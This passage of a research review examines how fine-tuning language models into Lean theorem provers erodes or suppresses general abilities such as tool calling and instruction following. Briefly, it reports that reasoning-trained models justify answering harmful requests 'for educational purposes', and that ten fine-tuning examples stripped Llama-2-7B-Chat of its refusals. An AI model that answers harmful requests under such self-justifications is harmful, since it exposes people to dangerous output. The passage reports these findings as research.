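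For the SFT model trained on thinking solutions, the four non-reasoning scores fell by 83%, 44%, 39% and 94%, an average of 65%. Its mathematics scores rose by 157% on average, so its index is about −41. The RL model's non-reasoning scores rose by an average of 52% and its mathematics scores by an average of 176%, which gives an index of +29.

The non-thinking SFT model lost less ability than the thinking one, 45% on average against 65%, but its index is much lower, at −250. This is because the index divides the loss by the gain in mathematics, and this model's mathematics scores rose by only 18%. The index therefore doesn't measure how much ability is left.

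Very low base scores also distort the index. The RL model's CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the model's gain outside mathematics. Without CoQA, the index would drop from 29 to about 5. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a small RL model by other developers, is an even odder case, with an index of 104.5. It got slightly worse on MC-TACO and IFEval and improved by one point each on CoQA and HaluEval, where its base model had scored 0.3% and 1.1%.

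The published results for "other reasoning", a group of science, programming, planning and medical questions, also contain errors. The RL model's published average is 60.0, but its four scores average 51.0. The published indices are 68.6 for the thinking SFT model and 79.6 for the RL model, but the formula gives 85.7 and 83.9. On the corrected figures, the two methods transfer about equally well to other kinds of reasoning, so the evidence for RL's advantage comes from the non-reasoning tests.

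Even there, much of the difference may come from how the models formatted their answers. The base model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice planning questions, which is below what guessing would normally score. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70%. It's more likely that the base model often failed to give an answer the grader could read than that mathematics problems taught the trained models so much about planning.

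The official Qwen3-14B assistant provides stronger evidence. Huan and colleagues found that it averaged 29.3% on the four non-reasoning tests with thinking on and 70.1% with thinking off. The weights were identical, so a switch in the prompt changed the average by 41 points, much more than the 25 points that the thinking SFT model seemed to lose.

In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a resignation email that first repeated the request word for word. The RL model wrote one. The SFT model deliberated about what the instructions meant, repeated itself for about 3,000 tokens, and still hadn't written the email when its output ended. That output would fail any test of email writing, but the model may well have been able to write the email if it had stopped deliberating. The format can't explain everything, however, because the non-thinking SFT model had no such deliberation in its training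 data and still lost 28 points on IFEval.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found the same pattern. All nine SFT models they list have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, and five of the six RL models have a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started from assistants that already followed instructions well, and so had more ability to lose, while all six RL models started from raw base models. Their controlled experiment avoids this problem, although its SFT learning rate was 50 times the RL one, so the training runs differed in more than the method.

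### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

The leading explanation is that RL changes a model's outputs less than SFT does. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly in style X 40% of the time, correctly in style Y 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. RL reinforces the correct answers the model already gives, so it tends to move the model toward 80% X and 20% Y, which keeps the original 4:1 ratio. SFT on answers that are all in style Y pushes the model toward 100% Y. Both models would then always answer correctly, but the SFT model's outputs would have changed more.

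The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln(new(y) / old(y)), summed over the possible answers y

The divergence is ln 2 (about 0.69) for the RL model and ln 10 (about 2.30) for the SFT model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved that, under certain simplifying conditions, RL ends up at the solution with the smallest such divergence among those that always earn the reward.

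They also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They ran dozens of settings for each method so that one bad learning rate couldn't decide the result. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT models that improved as much had large losses on those benchmarks, above all in mathematics. Across these models, the KL divergence from the parent on the new task explained about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a toy experiment with images of digits, it explained 96%.

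In the toy experiment, the model had to classify images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. This let Shenfeld and colleagues calculate which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behavior. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on examples the model itself produced, and a developer can get some of the same benefit from SFT with well-chosen examples. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, likewise found that SFT caused less forgetting when the training answers came from RL.

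Later work gives weaker support to KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderate on one dataset and often negative on another, though each figure came from only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a study of the model's internal components, however, found that RL preserved more of the parent model's circuits than SFT did, but learned more slowly.

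The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and reading financial charts, and found that RL caused catastrophic forgetting too. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which were probably in the models' pretraining data and so were easy to retain.

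Their theoretical point matters more for provers. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on prompts from the old task. A measurement on Lean prompts gives no such guarantee about conversation unless the two kinds of prompt are similar, which they aren't. Even the right measurement may guarantee little. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a divergence of just 0.001 per token, the bound is still 71% of the full range of rewards.

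Huan and colleagues measured divergence on tasks outside the training task. On IFEval prompts it was 0.283 for their non-thinking SFT model and 0.019 for their RL model, which fits with the SFT model's much lower score. But they also measured how far the models' internal activations had shifted, and on non-reasoning tasks the shift was almost the same for the RL model (36.9) and the thinking SFT model (38.2), even though their scores differed by 32 points. A developer who wants to know which abilities a prover has lost can't rely on these measures and will have to test the abilities directly.

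Another obstacle to relying on RL for provers is that a general model may almost never prove a hard theorem in Lean, which leaves RL with little to reward. In the LongCat team's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 1.2% of PutnamBench within 32 attempts. Developers therefore usually begin with SFT on proofs from another source. SFT lacks RL's protection against losing general ability, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's performance fell at this stage in *MathAdv*. The LongCat team reduced the problem by repeatedly generating new proofs with their latest model and training on those, which should have kept the model closer to its existing behavior.

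### Making supervised fine-tuning gentler

Provers will probably keep needing SFT, so it matters whether SFT has to damage general ability as much as it often does in typical practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuned models with the models they were trained from and found that they had lost an average of 33.2 points of general ability.

One possible cause of the lost ability is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, later published at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical calculations and on matching shopping searches to products. With a learning rate of 0.000001, the models usually learned the new task about as well as with larger rates and kept much more of their ability in mathematics, programming and following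 instructions. The paper lists Huan and colleagues' study, which used an SFT rate 50 times as high (0.00005), among those whose high rates may have exaggerated the damage.

Lin, Wang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task and a step size λ, the loss on general text is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone, so the limit doesn't fall to zero however gently one trains. In their experiments, too, small learning rates left some damage in certain cases. A related result is that the largest safe step gets smaller as the training examples contain more tokens that the model finds improbable. Lean proofs may contain many such tokens for a general model, in which case provers would need especially small steps, but nobody seems to have measured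 this.

Their comparison of remedies is also relevant to Goedel-Prover-V2, whose developers averaged its weights with those of the base model. On the medical task, this kind of averaging preserved more general ability than any other method, with an average score of 72.7% against 69.2% for plain SFT at the same low learning rate. But accuracy on the medical task itself was only 19.8%, against 53.4% for plain SFT. Averaging can protect general abilities by undoing most of the specialization, and how much it undoes depends on the weight given to each model.

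*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) makes the strongest case that forgetting results from developers' choices. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use tools, one combination of learning rate and batch size scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than another but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier ability. A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the setting that caused more forgetting. Prover developers run the same risk if they choose between versions of a model by counting the theorems each one proves.

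With careful tuning, a model gained 34.6 points on chemistry questions and lost 1.4 points of general ability. Questions from the American bar exam were harder to learn without such losses. The best compromise from careful tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while a method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Lean could resemble either case. The bar exam is the more likely match because Lean is an unfamiliar language with strict rules, but this is a guess.

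Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the losses appeared in tests where the model had to write something, such as code or a solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. The model may have kept knowledge that it had trouble expressing. Losses on different tests also tended to rise and fall together, and three of the nine test categories were enough to pick the same settings as all nine. This gives some reason to hope that LongCat's unreported abilities held up as well as the reported ones. But the nine categories included neither planning nor persuasion, and LongCat's training was very different.

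A low learning rate doesn't always preserve general ability. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model followed instructions less well, much as Huan and colleagues had found, and a smaller learning rate made the result worse. When Ren and colleagues continued for eight passes, the model recovered and then surpassed the base model. Its IFEval score rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, and its programming score from 37.5% to 55.1%.

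Ren and colleagues used the same learning rate as Huan and colleagues but trained for 640 steps. Huan and colleagues' SFT run lasted about 138 steps (1.5 passes through 47,000 problems in batches of 512), so it may have stopped near the bottom of the dip in performance. Ren and colleagues also noticed that responses became very long early in training and shortened again as performance recovered, which fits with the endless deliberation over the resignation email.

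The two pieces of advice may apply to different parent models. A raw base model first has to learn how to finish a long chain of reasoning, and it has few assistant habits to lose. Large steps are riskier for a model that already works as an assistant. Provers have been trained from both kinds of parent, so a single rule seems unlikely to suit them all.

Mixing general data into the training is the method closest to what the LongCat team did. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with one old and one new behavior. In this model, SFT on new examples alone eventually removes the old behavior completely. If a share λ of the training examples shows the old behavior, the trained model produces it with probability λ. A real language model can behave differently for different prompts, so it can presumably keep its conversational ability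 fully intact with a much smaller share of conversations in the training data than the simplified model suggests.

Experiments support this view. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined general data with a penalty for moving away from the parent model's outputs, in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A strong penalty almost eliminated forgetting but slightly slowed learning of the new task. A penalty one-tenth as strong let the models learn the new task fully and still cut forgetting to less than a seventh.

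Training on varied subjects may not be enough to preserve general ability, however. Huan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 232,000 examples from many fields, including business and chemistry, and included some tasks that need no reasoning. The model's IFEval score fell from 69.2% to 31.7%. The same teacher generated all the answers by the same method, so the model probably learned a single style of answering for every subject. The general data used to train a prover should perhaps include the kinds of reply that developers want the model to keep producing, such as short answers and conversations with several turns.

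### How far a trained skill spreads

A stronger version of this view holds that proof training could improve general ability, because skills carry over beyond the examples that taught them. Someone who learns to drive in a red car can also drive a blue one, since steering and braking don't depend on the color. If proving theorems teaches a model to break problems into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach, we might expect it to plan better too.

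Ren and colleagues ran a good test of this idea by fine-tuning models on solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solutions included long stretches of trial, error and checking. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 77.8% to 91.5% on 500 mathematics problems, from 37.5% to 43.8% on programming and from 44.1% to 53.0% on graduate-level science. On all three it beat a version trained on real mathematics problems whose solutions left out the deliberation. The model seems to have learned habits such as backtracking from the game and used them on other tasks.

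But the same training lowered its IFEval score from 64.2% to 61.3%. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained less than a point on the mathematics problems and lost more than 11 points on IFEval. Skills transfer best to tasks that reward the same habits, and in models strong enough to learn those habits rather than just copy the length of the answers. Backtracking might help with planning a project, but comforting a friend or negotiating a price calls for other skills, and searching for errors may even get in the way.

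Provers themselves are evidence that skill in one task spreads only so far to others. General models that excel at informal mathematics can still struggle with formal proofs. In the LongCat team's tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.2% of MiniF2F within 32 attempts, far below the 84.6% that the much smaller Goedel-Prover-V2-8B had achieved. Newer general models have since overtaken the small provers at writing single proof steps, but as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, this took further training and not just more informal skill. The car comparison works when the two tasks differ only on the surface. Lean differs from ordinary mathematics in its language, its library and its rules for what counts as a finished step, and conversation differs from both by much more.

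The habits that spread can also be unwelcome. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, models that learned long mathematical reasoning became more likely to answer harmful requests, even though their other scores improved. Their reasoning included justifications for answering, such as "for educational purposes". The effect was much smaller when the training solutions left out the thinking. A prover could therefore match its parent model on every test of ability and still be less safe in conversation. The LongCat team included safety examples in its training data but published no safety scores.

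## The view that lost abilities are suppressed, not erased

A prover that fails a test outside mathematics may still have the ability the test measures. The best evidence for this in an actual prover comes from *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026). They found that Goedel-Prover-V2 had almost completely lost the ability to call software tools, and they restored much of it with 100 training examples. They conclude that proof training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. That is probably right for simple tool calls, but their experiment can't rule out that the 100 examples retaught part of the skill.

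### How 100 examples brought back tool calls

A model calls a tool by writing short structured text that names a function and gives its inputs, and a program outside the model then runs the function. If a user asks about the weather in Oslo, for example, the model might have to name a function called `get_weather` and supply the city. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests this skill with functions for weather services, databases, file systems and much else. Its "non-live" part uses functions that the benchmark's developers chose, and its "live" part uses functions that users contributed. Some questions need one call, while others need several calls or a choice between functions.

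Chung and colleagues tested the 32B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 and its parent, Qwen3-32B. On the non-live part, the parent scored 89.44%, while the prover scored 4.56% after SFT and 18.13% after RL. Telling the prover explicitly to use tools didn't help.

To repair the prover, they wanted to train it on traces, which are records of a model using LeanSearch while it works. LeanSearch takes a plain-language description of a theorem and returns matching theorems from Lean's library. Neither model could produce good traces alone, because Qwen3-32B searched sensibly but only about 0.4% of its proofs compiled, and the prover wrote good proofs but never searched.

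Chung and colleagues therefore combined the two. Qwen3-32B worked through about 250,000 problems with the search tool. They kept its reasoning and searches but replaced its final proofs with new ones written by the prover, which raised the share of proofs that compiled to 21%. They kept only the traces whose proof compiled and used at least one theorem that the search had found. This left about 18,000 traces, from which they selected 100.

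After fine-tuning on those 100, the SFT version of the prover scored 83.83% on the non-live part of BFCL, although the traces contained no tool other than the Lean search. The recovery fraction, the share of the loss that the repair restored, is:

(83.83 − 4.56) / (89.44 − 4.56) = 79.27 / 84.88 ≈ 0.93

The same traces raised the RL version from 18.13% to 85.81%, a fraction of 0.95. The repair also helped with Lean itself. With 32 attempts per problem, the SFT version solved 48 of ProofNet's 186 problems, up from 40, and 45 of those 48 had a proof that used a theorem from the search. Its score on MiniF2F fell slightly, from 84.0% to 82.0%.

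The recovery was much weaker on the harder parts of BFCL. The table shows the scores for the SFT version, as percentages.

| Part of BFCL | Qwen3-32B | Prover | Prover after 100 traces | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 89.4 | 4.6 | 83.8 | 0.93 |
| Live calls | 81.9 | 6.1 | 72.9 | 0.88 |
| Several turns, basic | 63.5 | 0.0 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| Several turns, long context | 33.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.21 |
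| Several turns, missing input | 38.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.10 |
| Several turns, missing function | 50.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| Memory, average of three tests | 25.8 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.13 |

These weaker results are in categories that make up most of the leaderboard's overall score. EvalScope's *bfcl v4*, the documentation for a program that runs the benchmark, lists multi-turn conversations as 30% of the score and agentic tasks, which include memory, as 40%. Live and non-live calls together count for only 20%.

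Many of the traces contained several rounds of searching, so they gave the prover some practice at using a tool repeatedly. Adding more traces helped only up to a point. The basic several-turn score was 27.5% with 1,000 traces, 9.5% with 18,000 and 2.0% with 120,000. We can't tell from the experiment whether proof training did lasting damage to the prover's ability to follow a changing conversation or whether the repair needed examples of real conversations.

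### Knowing when not to call a tool

Another part of BFCL offers only functions that don't fit the user's request, so the right response is to call none of them. On this irrelevance test, the parent scored 80.00%, the prover 95.83% and the repaired prover 21.67%. The prover outscored its parent because it had lost the ability to call tools, not because its judgement had improved. A model that never calls a tool gets every one of these questions right. An average that included this test would hide part of the loss.

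The irrelevance test is more informative alongside a test where a function does fit. BFCL's live questions include both, and the table shows the percentage of questions on which each model called a tool.

| Model | When a function fits | When none fits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.8 | 26.6 | 67.2 |
| Prover after SFT | 6.3 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| With 100 traces | 100.0 | 79.8 | 20.3 |
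| With 18,000 traces | 93.8 | 59.8 | 33.9 |
| With 120,000 traces | 75.0 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

A model that called tools at random would show a difference near zero however often it called them, so the difference is a rough measure of how well a model judges when to call a tool. By this measure, the 100 traces restored only about 29% of what the prover had lost. This estimate is imprecise because the scores in the first column probably come from only 16 questions, since they move in steps of 6.25 points.

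Chung and colleagues think the repaired prover calls tools too often because every trace included a search, and they suggest adding examples where no tool is needed. This is plausible, since after the repair more than 99% of the prover's attempts at Lean problems included a search. But it doesn't explain why the problem was less severe with larger sets of traces, which also always included a search. Repetition may also have strengthened the habit of searching, since the prover went through the 100 traces 128 times but the 18,000 only once.

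### The argument for suppression

Before making the traces, Chung and colleagues tried blending the prover's weights with its parent's. They used SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, and tested blends from 0% to 100% parent in steps of 10 percentage points. As the parent's share rose, valid calls to the search tool returned, but the model solved far fewer problems in MiniF2F and ProofNet. No blend did well at both calling the tool and proving theorems. Some blends produced text that mentioned the tool but didn't successfully call it.

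They argue from this experiment and the repair that proof training had not erased the ability. If it had, they would expect recovery in proportion to the amount of data, no transfer from Lean searches to other tools and call formats, and no remaining awareness of tools. They observed the opposite in all three cases, but each observation has other explanations.

Training on 100 traces worked as well as training on 18,000, but the total amount of training was similar. The prover went through the 100 traces 128 times, which amounts to 12,800 examples, not far below the 18,000 in the largest set in that comparison. The result therefore shows that the prover didn't need many different traces, but not that it needed little training. The 100 traces were also unusually good, because the selection favored those with varied searches, several calls and proofs that used more of the theorems found. A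 run with 100 random traces and one or two passes would be a much better test of how little the prover needed.

The transfer to another call format is also less impressive than it sounds. Chung and colleagues contrast the XML-style calls in the traces with the JSON calls in BFCL, but the calls in the traces are also JSON objects, between XML tags. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for the parent's model family, gives a tool-call template with the same tags and almost the same instructions. The traces therefore trained the prover in its parent's format. Chung and colleagues don't report which format they used for BFCL, and if they used the parent's, the format didn't change between training and testing.

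The transfer to other tools is real, but it doesn't prove that the prover still had the ability, because training on one kind of tool can also help a model that never lost the skill. Qwen3.5-9B could already use tools when it was fine-tuned only on graphical-interface tasks in *OpenVisTool* (2026), and its visual search score rose by 14.1 points. But in *SciAgentGym* (2026), fine-tuning a model on everyday tools such as calendars and web search lowered its score with scientific tools by 4.9 points, so we can't assume that 100 Lean searches would teach every model to use a weather service.

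The blends that showed awareness of tools contain some of the parent's weights, so that awareness may have come from the parent. Still, it fits other evidence that choosing a tool and writing a valid call are partly separate inside a model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared a model that had learned tool use through RL with one that never made a correct call. The researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the internal activity of both models from a shared set of features. When they ran the second model on its reconstructed activity, it picked the right tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero, but never wrote the call in the required format. Goedel-Prover-V2 may similarly have lost mainly the format. If so, it may have kept the ability to match a request to a function and relearned the format from the traces.

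The prover's RL examples were all about Lean, yet its score on the non-live part of BFCL rose from 4.56% before RL to 18.13% after it. On simple Python functions, its score rose from 10.75% to 46.5%. It's hard to see how Lean proofs could have taught the model to call functions, so this looks like a suppressed ability coming back. But Goedel-Prover-V2's weights were averaged with the base model's again after RL, and this may have brought some tool use back directly.

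### The missing control

The biggest weakness of the experiment is that Qwen3-32B wrote the part of each trace that contains the searches. Fine-tuning on the traces therefore trained the prover to imitate its parent model at the skill it had lost. Chung and colleagues didn't use the traces to fine-tune a model that had never learned to call tools, so the experiment doesn't show how much the prover learned from the traces.

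Ideally, this control model would be the same size as the prover, have the same pretraining without the tool use, and go through the same Lean training. Suppose it also started near 5% on the non-live part of BFCL. If 128 passes through the 100 traces raised it to 80%, the traces alone could teach nearly the whole skill, and the prover's 84% would be very weak evidence that it had kept anything. If the control only reached 20%, most of the prover's recovery would have to come from something it had kept. A result of 50% would suggest that both the traces and what the prover had kept contributed.

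It would be even better to measure how fast each model learns. An erased ability, as defined earlier, takes about as much training to regain as to learn new. One can express this with a quantity that psychologists use for human memory, called savings:

savings = 1 − (steps the prover needs) / (steps the control needs)

Both models have to reach the same score. If the control needs 400 steps to reach 80% and the prover needs 40, the savings are 0.9 and the ability was mostly suppressed. If they need about the same number of steps, the savings are close to zero and the ability was erased.

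Building the control would take some work. A raw base model from the Qwen3 family is a possible substitute, since Qwen says these models don't know the chat template that Qwen3 uses for tool calls. But its pretraining text probably included some function calls, so it might learn faster than a model that had never seen one, which would make the prover's savings look smaller than they are.

Similar controls have worked well for other skills. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, including on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. They found the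 same with multiplication and division, using a comparison model trained only on addition and subtraction. So a model can keep much of a skill while behaving almost exactly like a model that never had it, and relearning speed can reveal the difference.

Looking inside the model is a less reliable substitute for this test. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught small models the birth cities of invented people, used several methods to make the models forget some of the cities, and compared the results with models that had never learned them. He also made models in which the facts were certain to survive, by freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones to withhold the answers. These models answered no better than the ones that had never learned the cities, but relearning could tell the two apart, and so could a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the city from the model's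 internal activity.

The two tests gave conflicting results when Kaleem applied them to standard methods of making a model forget. For Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the probes found about as little trace of the cities as in a model that had never learned them, which would suggest that the facts were gone. But when he retrained the model on half of the forgotten people, its answers about the other half improved much more than they would have in a model without the facts. If the same holds for provers, failing to find an ability with a probe is poor evidence that proof training erased it. However, Kaleem's models were tiny by current standards, and each fact was a single word.

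### Spurious forgetting

Studies of facts have an advantage over studies of tool use because they can use a repair that doesn't teach the test answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this with invented biographies in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university, and then taught it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

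They then trained the damaged model for one pass on the questions about half of the original data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half returned to nearly 100%, and it reached 96% even when they applied the repair at the end of training on the new people. One person's birthday gives no information about another's, so the model must have kept the facts. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and argue that the model had lost its alignment with the task, meaning its ability to apply what it knew to that kind of question.

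The repair used about 300,000 questions, if each attribute supplied one. Its size doesn't matter, because no number of questions about some people could teach the model about the others. The Lean traces are different, since practice with one tool can teach a model something about using another. Chung and colleagues therefore need a control that Zheng and colleagues didn't need.

Another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments is closer to the tool-use study. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey absolutely, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals, repeated ten times, brought that share back to about 99%. But ten examples might be enough to teach many models a behavior as simple as refusing, so this is weaker evidence of suppression than the biographies are.

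In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) proposes numerical rules for telling the two kinds of forgetting apart. Wang counts forgetting as spurious if the model's internal representations have changed little but the start of its answer has gone wrong, and says that training on 50 to 100 examples for one to three passes often reverses it. The repair of Goedel-Prover-V2 used a number of examples in that range but more than 40 times as many passes, so it doesn't meet the rule, even if the rule is sound. The rule also relies on how similar the internal representations are, and Kaleem's results suggest that such measures can miss an ability that relearning would reveal.

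Changing the prompt is the cleanest way to restore a lost ability, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed in 2024 that this can restore abilities that a model seems to have lost in fine-tuning. On their account, fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. A prover that treats every request as a request for Lean would fit this account. Goedel-Prover-V2 didn't respond to plain instructions to use tools, so an easy next test would be to include a few worked examples of tool calls in the prompt.

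### A shared shift and a slow erosion

These experiments show that forgotten facts can survive in a model, but not why the model fails to recall them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. They taught a model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, and gave each group its own set of possible answers, so that no hometown in group A, for example, appeared in group B. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's set. Its recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on group A, and then slowly and permanently declined. When the new people's answers came from both sets, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

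Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a very simple model, in which a vector called a key represents the subject of each fact:

key = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e

The vector μ is the same for every fact, e is different for each one, and α controls how much the keys have in common. The first layer of the model turns each key into a hidden state, and the second layer computes the answer from it. Training on a new fact changes the first layer, and because all keys share μ, this also moves the hidden states of old facts. To a close approximation, all the old hidden states move in the same direction at a speed proportional to α. The new answers all come from group B's half, so moving in this direction makes every answer in that half more likely. Group A's answers become less likely, even though the differences between the hidden states of its facts have barely changed.

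The recovery depends on normalization, a step in which the model rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a hidden state identifying one fact has length σ and the shared shift has length s. After rescaling, the identifying part makes up σ / √(s² + σ²) of the total length. With σ = 1, a shift of length 3 reduces this fraction from 1 to about 0.32, so the information is still present but small relative to the shift.

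At first, this helps the model learn the new facts, since the identifying parts of their hidden states point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. In the simple model, the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

σ · g₁ − s · g₂

Here g₁ measures how much the shared direction helps the model choose the correct new answers, and g₂ measures the same for the identifying parts. Early in training, g₁ is positive and g₂ is negative, so the shift grows. Later, g₁ falls to about zero and g₂ becomes positive, so the shift shrinks and the old facts become readable again. When Palit and colleagues removed the normalization step, the old facts never came back.

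The slow decline has a different cause. Each new fact also shifts each old fact's hidden state slightly, depending on how closely the two facts' keys happen to match. These small changes go in a different direction for each old fact, and they accumulate. The decline lasts because no single correction can undo thousands of unrelated changes, whereas removing one shared shift can restore thousands of facts at once. In a Transformer trained on the biographies, subtracting the average change in the model's output scores removed the collapse entirely and left only the slow decline.

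Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with random attributes, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall kept falling. The researchers think this is because the kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never reverses the shift. But when they removed the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix, the model could again recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

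Proof training seems likely to cause a shared shift of this kind, because the prompts resemble one another and the answers all use the vocabulary of Lean, a small part of what a general model can write. A Lean statement also contains many clues to its proof, as a product does to its manufacturer. If the comparison holds, the prover's old abilities will stay hidden through further proof training until someone intervenes. Proof training can also be long, which gives abilities time to erode. A prover may therefore have some abilities that are suppressed and others that are erased, and even an ideal repair might not restore them all.

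This suggests an experiment that avoids the main problem with the traces. One could remove the largest direction from the difference between each weight matrix of Goedel-Prover-V2 and the matching one in Qwen3-32B, and run BFCL again. The edit uses no examples of tool calls, so it can't teach the model how to make them. It moves the prover slightly back toward its parent, but by far less than the blends that lost much of their proving ability. If tool calls returned, that would be strong evidence of suppression. A negative result wouldn't rule suppression out, because the shift might take up more than one direction in such a heavily trained model.

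### From facts to skills

Much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from factual recall, and skills such as persuasion may not behave the same way. A model either gives the right fact or doesn't, but persuading someone requires knowing the subject, judging what the listener believes and planning what to say next. Proof training could suppress one of these abilities, erode another and leave the third unchanged.

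Some evidence concerns skills. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a language and arithmetic both survived in a hidden form. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on one language task after another and tested their commonsense reasoning, instruction following and object counting. They looked for changes inside the models using function vectors, which are patterns of internal activity that represent a task and that researchers extract while a model works through examples. They conclude that models forget mostly because they activate the wrong function for a prompt, and that fine-tuning doesn't overwrite the old function. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan give a similar account.

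In their experiments, Llama-3-8B-chat averaged 50.7% on the general tests before fine-tuning, or 56.3% with five worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on a series of writing tasks, it averaged 40.0% without examples and 40.1% with them. If the skills were still there, five examples weren't enough to bring them out. So a prover that fails to converse or persuade, even with a good prompt, may still have the ability. The same model lost about twice as much from writing tasks as from classification tasks, which is a bad sign for provers, since they train on writing long proofs.

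The experiments described here don't settle whether erosion would make a model less persuasive. If persuading someone depends on many small pieces of knowledge, slow damage to each of them could make a model gradually less persuasive, and no quick repair would fix it. But a model's training data also includes persuasion in advertisements, speeches, reviews and arguments of every kind. The model may have learned so many overlapping ways to persuade that losing some of them makes little difference.

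The control is also much harder to build. Developers can leave most examples of tool calls out of training, but they can't easily remove persuasion from a large collection of human writing, so there may never be a comparable model that hasn't learned it. Without one, we can't measure how long it takes to learn persuasion from nothing, so we can't directly test whether a prover's ability to persuade has been erased.

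The best substitute is to copy Zheng and colleagues' design and choose a repair that teaches as little as possible about the skill being tested. For example, one could train the prover on short, factual answers to everyday questions and then ask it to argue for a policy. If it argued as well as its parent model, the ability must have survived, since the answers would have taught it very little about persuasion. If it argued badly, we wouldn't know whether the ability was gone or just needed a different repair.

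## How to test conversation and planning in a prover

Nobody seems to have published a score for any specialized prover on instruction following, open-ended chat or planning. Tests for these abilities exist, and the weights of Goedel-Prover-V2 and its parent, Qwen3-32B, are public. Meituan has run some of these tests on a general model from the same family as its prover. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) covers instruction following and a chat test called ArenaHard-V2.

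A prover could score low on one of these tests because it has lost the ability being tested, or just because it has a strong tendency to write Lean. A test has to distinguish these causes before it can measure how much ability the prover has lost.

### How format can distort a score

Chat models take conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A model may do badly in a template it wasn't trained on, and a prover's developers may not have trained it on its parent's template. The template can also switch a model's thinking on or off. In Huan and colleagues' tests, that switch changed one Qwen3 model's average score by 41 points. Evaluators can control for these effects by running the prover and its parent in both templates, with thinking on and off where possible, and reporting every result.

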